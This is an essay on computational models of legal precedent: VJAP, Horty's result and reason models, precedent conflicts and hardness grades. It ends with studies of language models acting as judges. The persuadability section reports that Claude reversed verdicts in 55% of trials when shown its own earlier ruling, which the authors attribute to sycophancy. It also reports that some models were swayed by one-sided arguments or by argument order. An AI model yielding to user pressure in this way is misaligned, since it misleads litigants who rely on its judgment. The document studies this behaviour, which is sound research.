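At step 4, the precedent must involve the same effects on values but not necessarily the same factors. In the case that Grabmair labels *Am-Skier*, the plaintiff had a unique product, but the information was about customers and suppliers. VJAP cites *National Rejectors* for the defendant, where the product was also unique but others could reverse engineer it. Customer information and reverse engineering are different factors, but both weaken the plaintiff's property interest and strengthen the public's claim. The plaintiff can reply that nobody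 could reverse engineer the information in *Am-Skier*. HYPO and CATO would not have connected the two cases in this way, because they retrieve precedents by shared dimensions or factors.

VJAP learns its weights by a search method called simulated annealing. It starts with random weights and counts how many training cases it predicts correctly. It then changes one weight at random and keeps the change if the count doesn't fall. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the count, since a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck.

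An earlier version also gave each value an abstract weight, as Alexy's formula does. Grabmair removed these weights because they had no noticeable effect on the predictions. This is unsurprising, since the program can make a value matter more by raising the weights of all the effects on it.

### How well VJAP predicted

Grabmair started with the 186 cases used to test IBP and kept the 121 that had factors on both sides. Plaintiffs won 74 of these and defendants 47. In the leave-one-out test, the program learned from 120 cases and predicted the remaining one, repeating this for every case. In the five-fold test, it learned from about four fifths of the cases and predicted the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

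| Method | Leave-one-out | Five-fold |
|---|---|---|
| VJAP, citing only earlier precedents | 84.3 | 82.1 |
| VJAP, citing any precedent | 79.3 | 77.9 |
| VJAP without precedents | 71.1 | 71.5 |
| VJAP without trade-offs between issues | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| Sum of all weights, with no issues or arguments | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Naive Bayes | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| Decision tree | 77.7 | 83.5 |
| IBP, as Grabmair rebuilt it | 81.0 | 72.5 |
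| Rebuilt IBP without knock-out factors | 58.7 | 56.2 |
| Always "plaintiff" | 61.2 | 61.2 |

The best version of VJAP got 102 of the 121 cases right in the leave-one-out test, the same as Naive Bayes. Grabmair (2017), in *Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes*, calls the performance "competitive with common machine learning models". The dissertation does not test the differences for statistical significance, because the sample is small and not random. Nine of the cases also guided the program's development. The best version cites only earlier precedents, but it learned its weights from later cases too, so its predictions did not rely on past cases alone.

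Adding up the weights on each side predicted 97 cases correctly without using issues, precedents or arguments. Including these in VJAP therefore added at most five correct predictions, and about two in the five-fold test. VJAP's main advantage is that it can write out reasons for each prediction, but Grabmair did not ask lawyers to assess those reasons or compare them with the courts' opinions.

Trade-offs between issues made a larger difference. When VJAP could draw on any precedent, it got 96 cases right with these trade-offs and 84 without them. Grabmair considers this strong evidence that courts do not decide each requirement of a rule in isolation. In *Allen Manufacturing v Loika* (1958), for example, the plaintiff won despite having taken no security measures, apparently because the information was so valuable. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that strictly requires both value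 and efforts to maintain secrecy. However, the court may have seen evidence of secrecy that the list of factors omits.

VJAP usually gets *Allen* wrong because it finds no earlier case to support the trade-off. In *Franke* (1953), only the defendant's deception favored the plaintiff, while three factors favored the defendant, but the plaintiff still won. Giving deception enough weight to explain that result might lead to wrong predictions in other cases.

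### Dividing a baseball

VJAP has to predict a winner even when the two sides are almost equal, whereas courts sometimes have another option. The plaintiff won in *Thomas* (1975), but with one set of weights the program's confidence that he would win was 0.486, so it predicted that he would get nothing.

In October 2001, the baseball player Barry Bonds hit his record 73rd home run of the season into a San Francisco crowd. Alex Popov stopped the ball with his glove, but people knocked him down before he could secure it. Patrick Hayashi, who had done nothing wrong, picked it up. In *Popov v Hayashi*, Judge Kevin McCarthy could not tell whether Popov would have held on to the ball without the crowd's interference. He ruled that Popov deserved some protection because unlawful acts had interrupted his attempt to take possession, but that Hayashi had an equally strong claim. He ordered the men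 to sell the ball, which fetched $450,000, and split the money.

Bench-Capon and Sartor's model of the wild animal cases has no outcome in which Popov and Hayashi split the ball, so it gives no answer if their rules are equally strong. Grabmair's programs do give an answer, but it depends on how they break ties. VJAP finds for the defendant at exactly 0.5, so Hayashi would keep the ball, while the simple sum of weights gives ties to the plaintiff, so Popov would get it.

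Adding "split the proceeds" as a third outcome would not be enough. Factors in these models favour one side or the other, but the court split the proceeds because neither side's claim was stronger. The model would need a separate step that uses the result of the weighing to choose a remedy. That step could not simply treat the confidence as each side's share, because a confidence of 0.486 in *Thomas* doesn't mean that the plaintiff deserved 48.6 percent of his damages. Some disputes, such as whether a warrantless search was lawful, also have no middle outcome.

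### Do values share a scale?

All these calculations face the objection that values have no common unit. We can count months of absence and percentages of income, but we can't measure in the same way how much law enforcement is worth a given loss of privacy. If a judge gives privacy a weight of 0.7, the number only restates the judge's choice, even though it looks like a measurement.

The usual reply is that courts make such trade-offs anyway. In *Carney*, the Supreme Court had to allow or forbid the search, and by allowing it accepted some loss of privacy for the sake of law enforcement. A line drawn between decided cases records such choices without requiring a scale that existed before them, and it makes later choices easier to check for consistency with earlier ones.

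This is a good answer to the claim that values can't be compared at all. But it doesn't show that a particular set of numbers is correct, and VJAP's results give some reason for doubt. Grabmair recorded the weights from all 121 leave-one-out runs, any two of which shared 119 of their 120 training cases. The weight given to a plaintiff's failure to take any security measures, as a waiver of its property interest, was usually high. But the weight given to a noncompetition agreement, as protection of confidentiality, was spread almost evenly from 0 to 1. The search was short, which may explain part of this spread. After trying 75 random sets of weights, each run made only 225 changes to single weights, or about four for each of the 55. Even so, a judge could hardly justify a decision by citing a weight that might have been very different in another run.

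People can make some comparisons without numbers. Most would agree that a few marks in the sand matter less than a season's catch, even if they couldn't say how much less. The case of the motor home on the residential site is harder, because neither the loss of privacy nor the risk of losing evidence is trivial.

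## What precedents settle and what they leave open

A judge bound by precedent may decide a case on values only if past decisions leave the outcome open. In 2011 the philosopher John Horty proposed two tests for this, the result model and the reason model, and much of the later work on precedential constraint builds on them. Under both, the precedents force an outcome if it is the only one consistent with them. Otherwise the judge may develop the law in either direction, as Liu, Lorini and colleagues explain in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (2022).

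### The result model

The result model looks only at the factors and outcomes of past cases. A precedent forces the same side to win a new case if two conditions hold:

- The new case has every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent.
- The new case has no factor favouring the loser that the precedent lacked.

This is a fortiori reasoning, since every difference between the cases strengthens the winner's position. In HYPO's terms, the losing side has no way to distinguish the precedent. The model also works with dimensions, where the new case must be at least as good for the winner on every dimension.

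Liu and colleagues use the example of a trade secret case that the plaintiff won. The defendant had deceived the plaintiff, who had taken security measures, but the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. A later plaintiff with the same two strengths and only one of the weaknesses must also win. If another plaintiff was deceived but took no security measures, the precedent doesn't force a win, because the defendant can point to the missing measures.

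### The reason model

Judges usually explain their decisions, and they may rely on only some of the winner's factors. In the reason model, a precedent therefore includes the set of factors that the court gave as its reason. The decision ranks this reason, R, above the set of all the loser's factors, L. It also ranks any set of factors for the winning side that contains R above any subset of L.

Precedents are inconsistent if they rank X above Y and also Y above X. A court deciding a new case must choose an outcome and a reason that do not create such a contradiction.

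Suppose the court in the trade secret example gave deception alone as its reason. The plaintiff who took no security measures must then win if the only factor against him is that the information was available elsewhere. A decision against him would rank that factor above deception, but the precedent ranks deception higher. The reason model therefore constrains later courts more than the result model does, unless courts always cite every factor in the winner's favour, in which case the two models coincide. The reason model still leaves many cases open. For instance, the precedent does not rank bribing an employee against the ease of reverse engineering the product.

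### *Young* under both models

When the court heard *Young*, the precedents were *Pierson*, where the only factor was lack of possession, and *Keeble*, where the plaintiff's livelihood and land outweighed his lack of possession. Under the result model, neither precedent settles *Young*. The plaintiff's case was stronger than Post's because he was earning a living, but weaker than Keeble's because he was not on his own land and his opponent was also earning a living.

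The reason model also allows either side to win, but it limits the reasons the court can give. The limits depend on why Keeble won:

| Reason for the decision in *Keeble* | Can the defendant win *Young* on lack of possession alone? | Can he win on lack of possession plus his own livelihood? | Can the plaintiff win on his livelihood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livelihood alone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Livelihood and land together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

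If Keeble's livelihood alone was enough for him to win *Keeble*, then livelihood outranks lack of possession, and a court can't reverse that ranking in *Young*. The court can still rank lack of possession and the defendant's livelihood together above the plaintiff's livelihood, because no precedent settles that comparison. If Keeble also needed his land to win, *Keeble* does not show how livelihood compares with lack of possession.

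The defendant's two winning theories in Bench-Capon and Sartor's model fit these two readings. In T4b, livelihood alone prevails in *Keeble*, and the decision in *Young* rests on both of the defendant's factors. In T3c, livelihood and land prevail together in *Keeble*, and the decision in *Young* rests on lack of possession alone. Each theory needed an arbitrary preference, but the reason model permits adding one. A judge who is free to decide either way has to add some ranking, which only has to be consistent with the existing ones.

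The reason model ranks factors without regard to the values they serve, so it would also let the defendant win on his livelihood alone. Bench-Capon and Sartor rule this out, because both livelihoods promote productivity. The reason model also can't extend *Keeble* to the farmer with the rabbits, whose claim serves the same values as Keeble's but rests on different factors.

This assumes that we know the reason for the decision in *Keeble*. Holt emphasised livelihood, but the reports of the case conflict. Bench-Capon notes that courts often leave the reason implicit, and later judges identify it when they cite the case. The precedent therefore constrains later judges only as far as they agree on what the earlier court decided. A judge who wants the defendant to win *Young* on lack of possession alone could say that Keeble won partly because of his land.

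### Do abstract findings bind later courts?

Courts also give reasons in abstract terms, like those in the upper levels of CATO's hierarchy. Several researchers have extended Horty's models to include these intermediate factors. Bench-Capon objects that such models can give wrong outcomes, because one basic factor may establish an intermediate factor more strongly than another does.

The debate uses the example of a family whose parents, Jack and Jo, try to make consistent decisions about their children. Max folded his clothes but was inattentive in class, and Jo let him have ice cream. His sister Emma made her bed but interrupted her teacher. Folding clothes and making the bed are both ways of tidying the room, which counts as behaving well at home. Inattention and interrupting both count against good behaviour at school.

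If Jo's decision means that good behaviour at home outweighs bad behaviour at school, Jack must let Emma have ice cream too. Bench-Capon thinks Jack may refuse, because he could regard interrupting a teacher as worse than not paying attention. Jo decided that folding clothes outweighs inattention, and Jack can consistently decide that interrupting outweighs making the bed. Bench-Capon concludes that only basic factors, such as folding clothes, should constrain later decisions, while intermediate factors, such as behaviour at home, help to explain them.

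Canavotto and Horty disagree in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, arguing that his approach gives up the ability to describe decisions in abstract terms and to justify them by ranking abstract factors. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025), in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, agree with them, but point out that this argument doesn't answer the objection about strength, and offer two replies of their own.

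They first reply that Max's case binds Jack only if he describes Emma's case in abstract terms. In van Woerkom's hierarchical version of the result model, Emma must get ice cream if she behaved at home, which requires her to have tidied her room. Max's case alone establishes that she tidied her room only if she folded her clothes, and she did not. But if Jack has already found that she tidied her room, he must follow Max's case and give her ice cream. Prakken and van Woerkom concede that this version cannot properly express that interrupting is worse than inattention.

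Their second reply treats the intermediate factors as dimensions. Suppose Max scores 2 for behaviour at home and 3 for behaviour at school. Emma scores 3 at home, because making a bed tidies a room more than folding clothes does, but nobody has scored her behaviour at school. Max's case requires Jack to give Emma ice cream only if she did at least as well as Max in both places. She interrupted the teacher at school and Max did not, so his case does not establish that she deserves at least a 3 there, and Jack may refuse. If she had only been inattentive, as Max was, Jack would have to give her the ice cream.

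This handles the example as Bench-Capon wants and keeps the intermediate factors. Prakken and van Woerkom add that basic factors also vary in strength, since a child can be more or less inattentive, so Bench-Capon's objection applies equally to the simpler models he prefers. But their solution needs someone to judge that making the bed counts for more than folding clothes, which no precedent settles. They also leave open whether existing common law treats intermediate findings as binding.

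Bench-Capon's objection is at least as serious for the model he developed with Sartor, because its rankings of values are even more abstract and don't reflect how strongly a factor serves a value.

### When precedents clash

Horty's models normally start from consistent precedents, but real courts sometimes contradict each other. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, give this example:

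| Case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security measures | Disclosure to outsiders, product open to reverse engineering | Plaintiff |
| 2 | Security measures, deception by the defendant | Product open to reverse engineering | Defendant |
| 3 | Security measures, deception by the defendant | Disclosure to outsiders, product open to reverse engineering | Undecided |

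The plaintiff won Case 1, but the plaintiff in Case 2 had a stronger claim and lost. Under the result model, Case 1 forces a win for the plaintiff in Case 3, and Case 2 forces a win for the defendant in the same case.

Di Florio and colleagues resolve such conflicts by adding the date of each decision and the rank of the court. They base their ranking on the civil courts of England and Wales, with the Supreme Court at the top, followed by the Court of Appeal, the High Court and the county courts. In the model, higher courts bind lower ones, and the Court of Appeal and the High Court also bind themselves, while the Supreme Court may depart from its own decisions. If binding precedents conflict, the higher court's decision prevails. If both come from the same court, the later one prevails.

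Suppose the High Court has to decide Case 3. If the Court of Appeal decided Case 1 and the Supreme Court later decided Case 2, then the Supreme Court overruled Case 1 and the defendant should win. But if the High Court decided Case 2 instead, it went against a binding precedent without the authority to do so. Lawyers call such a decision *per incuriam* (made through lack of care). It loses its binding force, so the plaintiff should win.

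These exceptions can affect each other. A *per incuriam* decision cannot overrule anything, so the precedent it rejected still binds. A decision that ignores a precedent is not *per incuriam* if a court with the power to do so had already overruled that precedent. A lower court must follow a higher court's decision even if it was *per incuriam*, as English law established in *Cassell v Broome*. So a program may have to trace a long chain of earlier decisions to find out whether one precedent binds.

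The chain does not always lead to a single answer. Di Florio and colleagues allow cases decided on the same day or in the same week to count as simultaneous, because neither court could have taken the other's decision into account. If the highest court decided two relevant cases in opposite ways simultaneously, neither rank nor date determines which decision to follow. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, had already looked for the conditions under which rank and date give a clear answer.

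The rank of the courts and the dates of the decisions can show which of two conflicting decisions has authority, but the overruled one may have served the law's purposes better. Anyone who infers a ranking of values from past cases still needs this information, because otherwise the ranking could come from decisions that no longer bind anyone.

### How a ranking of values changes

Courts can also change a ranking gradually. Berman and Hafner studied a change in how New York courts choose which place's law governs a dispute involving more than one place, such as a car accident between New Yorkers in Ontario. The territorial rule selects the law of the place where the accident happened, and the centre-of-gravity rule selects that of the place most closely connected with the dispute. The territorial rule is more predictable, but the centre-of-gravity rule takes more account of the parties' circumstances.

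Zheng, Grossi and Verheij (2021) analyse seven of these cases in *Hardness of Case-Based Decisions*. The first type of claim in the table falls under tort law, which deals with wrongs such as negligence.

| Case | Type of claim | Rule applied |
|---|---|---|
| *Smith v Clute* (1938) | Tort | Territorial |
| *Kerfoot v Kelley* (1945) | Tort | Territorial |
| *Auten v Auten* (1954) | Contract | Centre of gravity |
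| *Kaufman v American Youth Hostels* (1959) | Tort | Territorial |
| *Haag v Barnes* (1961) | Contract | Centre of gravity |
| *Kilberg v Northeast Airlines* (1961) | Tort | Territorial, except for damages |
| *Babcock v Jackson* (1963) | Tort | Centre of gravity |

The new rule first appeared in a contract case, where it did not contradict any tort precedents. *Kilberg* then made an exception to the old rule in a tort case, and *Babcock* replaced the old rule. *Babcock* overruled the reasoning in *Kaufman*, although *Kaufman* concerned a negligent travel guide and *Babcock* a negligent driver. Courts rarely overrule a case explicitly, but *Babcock* also implicitly overruled *Kerfoot*, which a court might have decided differently after 1963.

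A model that ranks factors can accommodate *Auten* without contradiction, because contract and tort cases have different factors. A model that ranks values might already contain a contradiction in 1954, if the same purposes were at stake in both fields. It would then need a separate ranking for each field or a ranking that can change over time. Zheng and colleagues represent the change in the law by treating *Babcock* as a landmark case with priority over all the others. This does not explain why the court thought the law should change.

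### Measuring how hard a case is

Zheng and colleagues also use these cases to measure how hard a legal question is at a given time. They compare the argument for answering yes with the argument for answering no, giving each the strongest label that applies:

- **Conclusive:** at least one past case matches the situation, and every matching case supports the argument.
- **Presumptive:** a matching case supports the argument, and no matching case has higher priority.
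- **Coherent:** at least one matching case supports the argument.
- **Incoherent:** no matching case supports it.

A question is easier the further apart its two labels are. If two pairs of labels are equally far apart, the pair with the stronger labels is easier. Only seven pairs are possible, so there are seven grades of hardness. In grade 1, the easiest, one argument is conclusive and the other is incoherent. In grade 3, one is presumptive and the other is coherent, and in grade 5 both are presumptive. In grade 7, no matching case supports either answer.

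The table shows the grades after the decisions of each period:

| Question | 1938–45 | 1954–59 | 1961 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the territorial rule apply in full to a tort case? | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Should a tort case have an exception for damages? | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Should the centre-of-gravity rule apply to a tort case? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Should the centre-of-gravity rule apply to a case of any type? | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

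*Kilberg* moved the first question from grade 1 to grade 5, although three earlier tort cases had applied the territorial rule in full. The labels don't depend on how many cases support each side. *Babcock* then made the question easier, because its higher priority favours one answer.

Just before *Babcock*, the question of whether to apply the centre-of-gravity rule to a tort case was as easy as possible, and the answer from precedent was no, but the court answered yes. The grades therefore measure how far the precedents agree, which may be a poor guide to what a court with the power to change the law will do. The broader question in the last row had been at grade 5 since 1954, which was some warning of the change.

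The grades also depend on how one describes the case. If we describe *Young* as it stood before the decision by all three of its factors, no precedent matches and the case is at grade 7. If we mention only the lack of possession, *Pierson* and *Keeble* both match but support opposite sides, which gives grade 5. If we mention the lack of possession and the plaintiff's livelihood but leave out the defendant's, only *Keeble* matches, so the case is at grade 1 and the plaintiff wins.

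### Do these models constrain too little?

A judge might complain that these models give no answer just when one is needed. An experiment that Prakken (2025), in *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications*, describes suggests how often this can happen. Joep Nouwens, a master's student at Utrecht University, used 15,843 Dutch decisions on whether people were medically fit to drive, described by 123 dimensions. He took 80 percent of them as precedents and tested several methods on the rest:

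| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Follow the most similar past case | 92 |
| Follow precedential constraint; if it doesn't settle the case, predict "fit" | 70 |
| Follow precedential constraint; if it doesn't settle the case, predict "unfit" | 64 |
| Follow precedential constraint; if it doesn't settle the case, follow the most similar past case | 91 |

If "fit" and "unfit" were the only outcomes, we can estimate from these figures how many cases the precedents left unsettled. The second and third methods agree on the settled cases and give opposite answers on the others, so exactly one of them is right about each unsettled case. Their accuracies add up to 134 percent, which is possible only if at most about 66 percent of cases were unsettled. The fourth method could have reached 91 percent only if at least about 48 percent were unsettled. So the more than 12,000 precedents still left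 roughly half to two thirds of the cases open.

The large number of dimensions probably explains much of this. A precedent forces an outcome only if the new case is at least as strong on all 123 dimensions. Precedents might force outcomes more often in lawsuits described by a handful of factors. Following the most similar case hides the problem, because it always gives a verdict without showing whether the precedents required it.

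The wild animal cases show the same shortage on a small scale. Their four factors form nine combinations in which each side has at least one factor. Before *Young*, the result model settles only one of these, an exact repeat of *Keeble*, and the reason model settles two if Keeble's livelihood was the reason he won. If the defendant then wins *Young* on lack of possession and his own livelihood together, the reason model settles three. The theory T4b settles seven, but the four extra combinations all involve the plaintiff's land, and T4b settles them only because it leaves the land out.

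Case-based models leave some cases open partly because they don't go beyond what courts have decided. A judge who wants more answers has to add assumptions about which factors matter or how values rank, and has to justify those assumptions separately.

Precedents can also settle more than how factors weigh against each other. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021), in *Precedential Constraint*, distinguish precedents that resolve conflicts between factors from those that divide a case into issues and those that determine which facts count as a factor. *Pierson* is usually described with only one factor, so it settles almost nothing about weighing, but it does establish that chasing an animal does not amount to possessing it, which was the question the court had to answer.

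## Language models as judges of disputed cases

When precedents leave a case open, competent judges can disagree about it. Several judges hear an appeal together, and appeal courts often publish dissents by those who would have decided it the other way. Researchers have used these split decisions to test how language models judge hard cases. These cases have no agreed right answer, so most of the experiments change a detail that should matter little or not at all and check whether the model's verdict changes.

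### Asking the same question twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether models answer consistently when the wording of a question stays the same. They took 500 split decisions of the US federal courts of appeals and had OpenAI's o1 condense each into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side. They changed the names so that models would be less likely to recognise the cases. They then put each question 20 times to three models from late 2024, using the settings that should make the answers as repeatable as possible.

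Claude 3.5 Sonnet named different winners in different runs on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4 percent. This measure is strict, because one stray answer in 20 makes a question unstable, and many of the questions that were unstable for GPT-4o and Gemini only just met that threshold. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, about twice as many as chance would produce. Instability depends mostly on the model, so it is a poor sign that the law on a question is unusually uncertain.

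A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite verdicts, and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed arguments or interests differently in the two answers. In a dispute about commercial speech, for example, the state could restrict the speech only as far as necessary to serve its interest, and the model's answers differed on whether the restriction met this test.

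Virginia's highest court removed a judge, James Shull, for settling a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. An unstable model is harder to detect, because a litigant who sees only one well-argued opinion can't tell that another run would have favoured the other side.

### Why a judge should be open to persuasion

Lawyers have long held that a judge must hear both sides. This is fairer to the parties, and it can lead to better decisions because an advocate may raise a point the judge would have missed. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a hearing is worth little if nothing a party says could change the result.

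But a judge also has to reach an independent view. If the more skilful advocate always won, the verdict would depend on who could find or afford that advocate. Suttle and Lillis do not propose how persuadable a judge should be, which they regard as a political question about what people expect of their courts. They also note that nobody has yet measured senior lawyers and judges in the same way.

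### Measuring persuadability

Suttle and Lillis used 15 split decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, for a total of 1,200 arguments across the four models. For half of the arguments, the model was given only the facts and the legal question. For the other half, it was also given a summary of the arguments made in the real case.

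The judges were 20 configurations of models from 2025, most of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning. In each of about 24,000 trials, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, each by a different advocate, and named a winner.

Because the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, each advocate should win about half the time before a judge that ignores their arguments. For a pair of advocates that won *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* trials, persuadability is:

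*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

If one advocate wins 75 percent of the trials, *p* is 0.25, and if one wins them all, *p* is 0.5. The judge's overall score is the average of *p* over the six possible pairs. A judge that ignored the arguments would still score about 0.04, because with roughly 100 trials per pair, one advocate will usually come out slightly ahead by chance.

Every judge scored significantly above chance, with averages between 0.08 and 0.20. The table shows seven of the 20 configurations. The first two columns of results come from trials in which the advocates had seen only the facts and the legal question. The other columns come from follow-up tests, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro.

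| Judge | Average persuadability | Stronger advocate's win rate, most unequal pair (%) | Verdict changed when order reversed (%) | Verdict changed by a one-sided argument (%) | Same, when also shown its own earlier verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 0.10 | 73 | 18 | 11 | 55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more thinking | 0.11 | 67 | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 72 | 17 | 17 | 11 |
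| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 0.19 | 90 | 16 | 76 | 59 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 0.20 | 82 | 26 | 93 | 69 |
| Magistral Small | 0.11 | 72 | 38 | 86 | 92 |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 63 | 58 | 82 | 77 |

The most unequal pair of advocates was usually GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. When DeepSeek was the judge, the better advocate in that pair won nine times out of ten, even though the cases had divided appeal judges and the sides were assigned at random.

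### Low scores with different causes

GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning changed 58 percent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. Deciding by coin toss would change about half. The model's low score in the first column makes it look like the most independent judge, but probably means that it could not tell a strong argument from a weak one.

Suttle and Lillis tested this explanation by removing one of the advocates. Each judge first decided a case from the facts alone, then received an argument written by GPT-5.1 for the losing side. GPT-5 nano changed its verdict in 82 percent of these trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11 percent. In 13 of the 15 cases, Claude also favoured one party significantly more often than the other, regardless of which advocates appeared. Claude's verdicts therefore seem to have depended more on the cases themselves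 than on the advocates' arguments. GPT-5 nano seems to have followed whatever argument it read, which left it no basis for choosing between two opposing ones.

Claude changed its verdict much more often when the prompt included its own earlier verdict as part of a conversation. It did so in 55 percent of trials, although the opposing argument was the same. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, meaning that models trained to be helpful tend to agree with the user. A courtroom with two opposing advocates largely removes the problem, because the judge cannot agree with both. The problem could return if a losing party could ask the same model to reconsider.

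The effect of order is harder to interpret for the steadiest models. With no arguments to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual verdict 92 percent of the time. At that rate, two runs will disagree in between 8 and 15 percent of cases even if nothing changes, so the 11 percent of its verdicts that changed with the order may be ordinary instability. Claude Sonnet gave its usual verdict 97 percent of the time, which would produce disagreement in at most 6 percent of cases. But 18 percent of its verdicts changed with the order, which is good evidence that the order of the arguments, or the arguments themselves, made it less stable. Eight of the 20 configurations also consistently favored either the party that came first or the party that came second.

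### Legal content or rhetoric?

Suttle and Lillis tried several ways of telling whether an advocate won by raising a good legal point, which helps the judge, or only by writing more fluently.

They first had an advocate argue against itself, briefing only one version on the arguments from the real case. The briefed version won more often in all eight combinations of two advocates and four judges, with win rates from 51 to 68 percent. Legal content therefore matters to some extent, though only one of the eight results was significant on its own. The briefing helped GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, more than it helped GPT-5.1.

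They also compared countries, assuming that models have learned more American law than Irish law. If judges respond to legal content, better arguments should have more effect where the judge has learned enough law to distinguish them from worse ones. Persuadability was lower for Irish cases than for American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. But there were only five cases from each country, and the Irish cases may instead have had more obvious winners.

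Two law graduates then read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair written for the same side of the same case, and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest overall, as the model judges did. Neither rated GPT-4o's lowest, although the model judges consistently found them the least persuasive. This suggests the model judges respond to something these readers did not value. But the readers are a weak standard, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than if they had guessed.

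Suttle and Lillis classified the arguments by whether they relied mainly on the text of the law, its purpose, its fit with the rest of the legal system, or precedent. Purpose is the category closest to the values in Bench-Capon and Sartor's model. Arguments that relied mainly on purpose won less often than those that relied on text. GPT-5.1, the best advocate, relied mainly on purpose 36 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for GPT-4o.

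This doesn't show that model judges undervalue purposes. An advocate will naturally lead with the text of the law when it supports their side, and may have only the law's purpose to argue from when it doesn't. The labels are also unreliable, since the model that assigned them matched the human label for the main argument only half the time. A better test would give the judge the same case and vary only the purpose of the law. Suttle and Lillis only recorded which arguments their advocates chose, whereas Nunes and colleagues have studied purposive reasoning by language models directly.

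### Precedent, sympathy and justice

Other experiments use cases in which the law does point to one answer, and add something that might tempt a judge away from it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The question was whether he was guilty of aiding the atrocities even if he had not specifically directed his help towards them.

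The experiment varied the precedent and the general's character, although his character had no bearing on the legal question. Half the participants received a real precedent under which specific direction was necessary, and the rest received one under which it was not. The general was either a remorseful man who later helped lead a reconciliation commission or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal.

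The human judges gave the precedent little weight and tended to favour the remorseful defendant. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as law students had in a later run of the experiment. Legal scholars call the students' approach formalism. Legal realism is the view that judges also respond to policy, morality and sympathy. In an earlier version of the paper, Posner and Saran (2025) reported that they had tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the human judges.

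Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), also concerns which place's law applies to an accident, as the New York cases did. A passenger injured in a car accident has suffered $750,000 of non-financial harm, such as pain. Kansas law would limit her award for this harm to $250,000, but Nebraska law has no limit. In some versions the court sits in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. In others it sits in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment treats this as the state where both parties live.

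GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro always gave the answer that the experiment counted as correct. The 61 federal judges who had decided the same dispute gave that answer 52 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed between the two states. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party.

Some of the judges' "errors" may not be errors, because a test such as "most significant relationship" gives judges discretion, and a judge might reasonably think that the place of the accident mattered more. This can't explain all of the errors, since the Wyoming rule gives judges no such discretion. Posner and Saran also suggest that human departures from the formal law may help it develop and keep it acceptable to the public. *Babcock* is a New York example, since a perfectly formalist judge in 1963 would have applied the old territorial rule.

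In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied how language models balance law against justice. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice, while the humans balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them only somewhat less rigid.

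In Bench-Capon and Sartor's terms, each instruction seems to have put one value so far above the other that the amount at stake no longer mattered. A court makes the same mistake when it refuses to let a fishing crew leave a few marks on a private beach.

Katz and Zamir also found that giving the models precedents had little effect, which appears to conflict with *Judge AI*. The results may differ because the precedents served different purposes. In the war crimes appeal, the precedent established what the law required. A precedent may add little when a model already has a clear rule to apply, just as the largest models ignored past refund decisions when they had written criteria.

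In Katz and Zamir's study, the models varied much less than the human participants. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of criminal sentencing, found that every model stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. The paper treats this as a sign of accuracy, but a model that gave every defendant a middling sentence could also do well on that measure. The unstable answers that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found are compatible with models being more consistent than people in these experiments, since their questions came from cases that had divided the courts. A fair comparison for hard cases would need many human judges to decide the same cases.

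### Judging with someone else's philosophy

A judge's general views about law can also affect a verdict. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise and apply such views, but did not measure the models' own leanings. They used 489 US Supreme Court cases from 2005 to 2025, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. The models described opinions on 14 scales, such as whether the author leaned towards natural law, which ties law to morality, or legal positivism, which separates the two. The models agreed with law-trained readers about as often as the readers agreed with each other.

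The models then had to predict how a justice would answer the main legal question in a case. They received the facts and a profile compiled from the justice's earlier opinions, but not the justice's name. The task resembles giving a judge a particular audience's ranking of values and asking for the verdict that follows from it.

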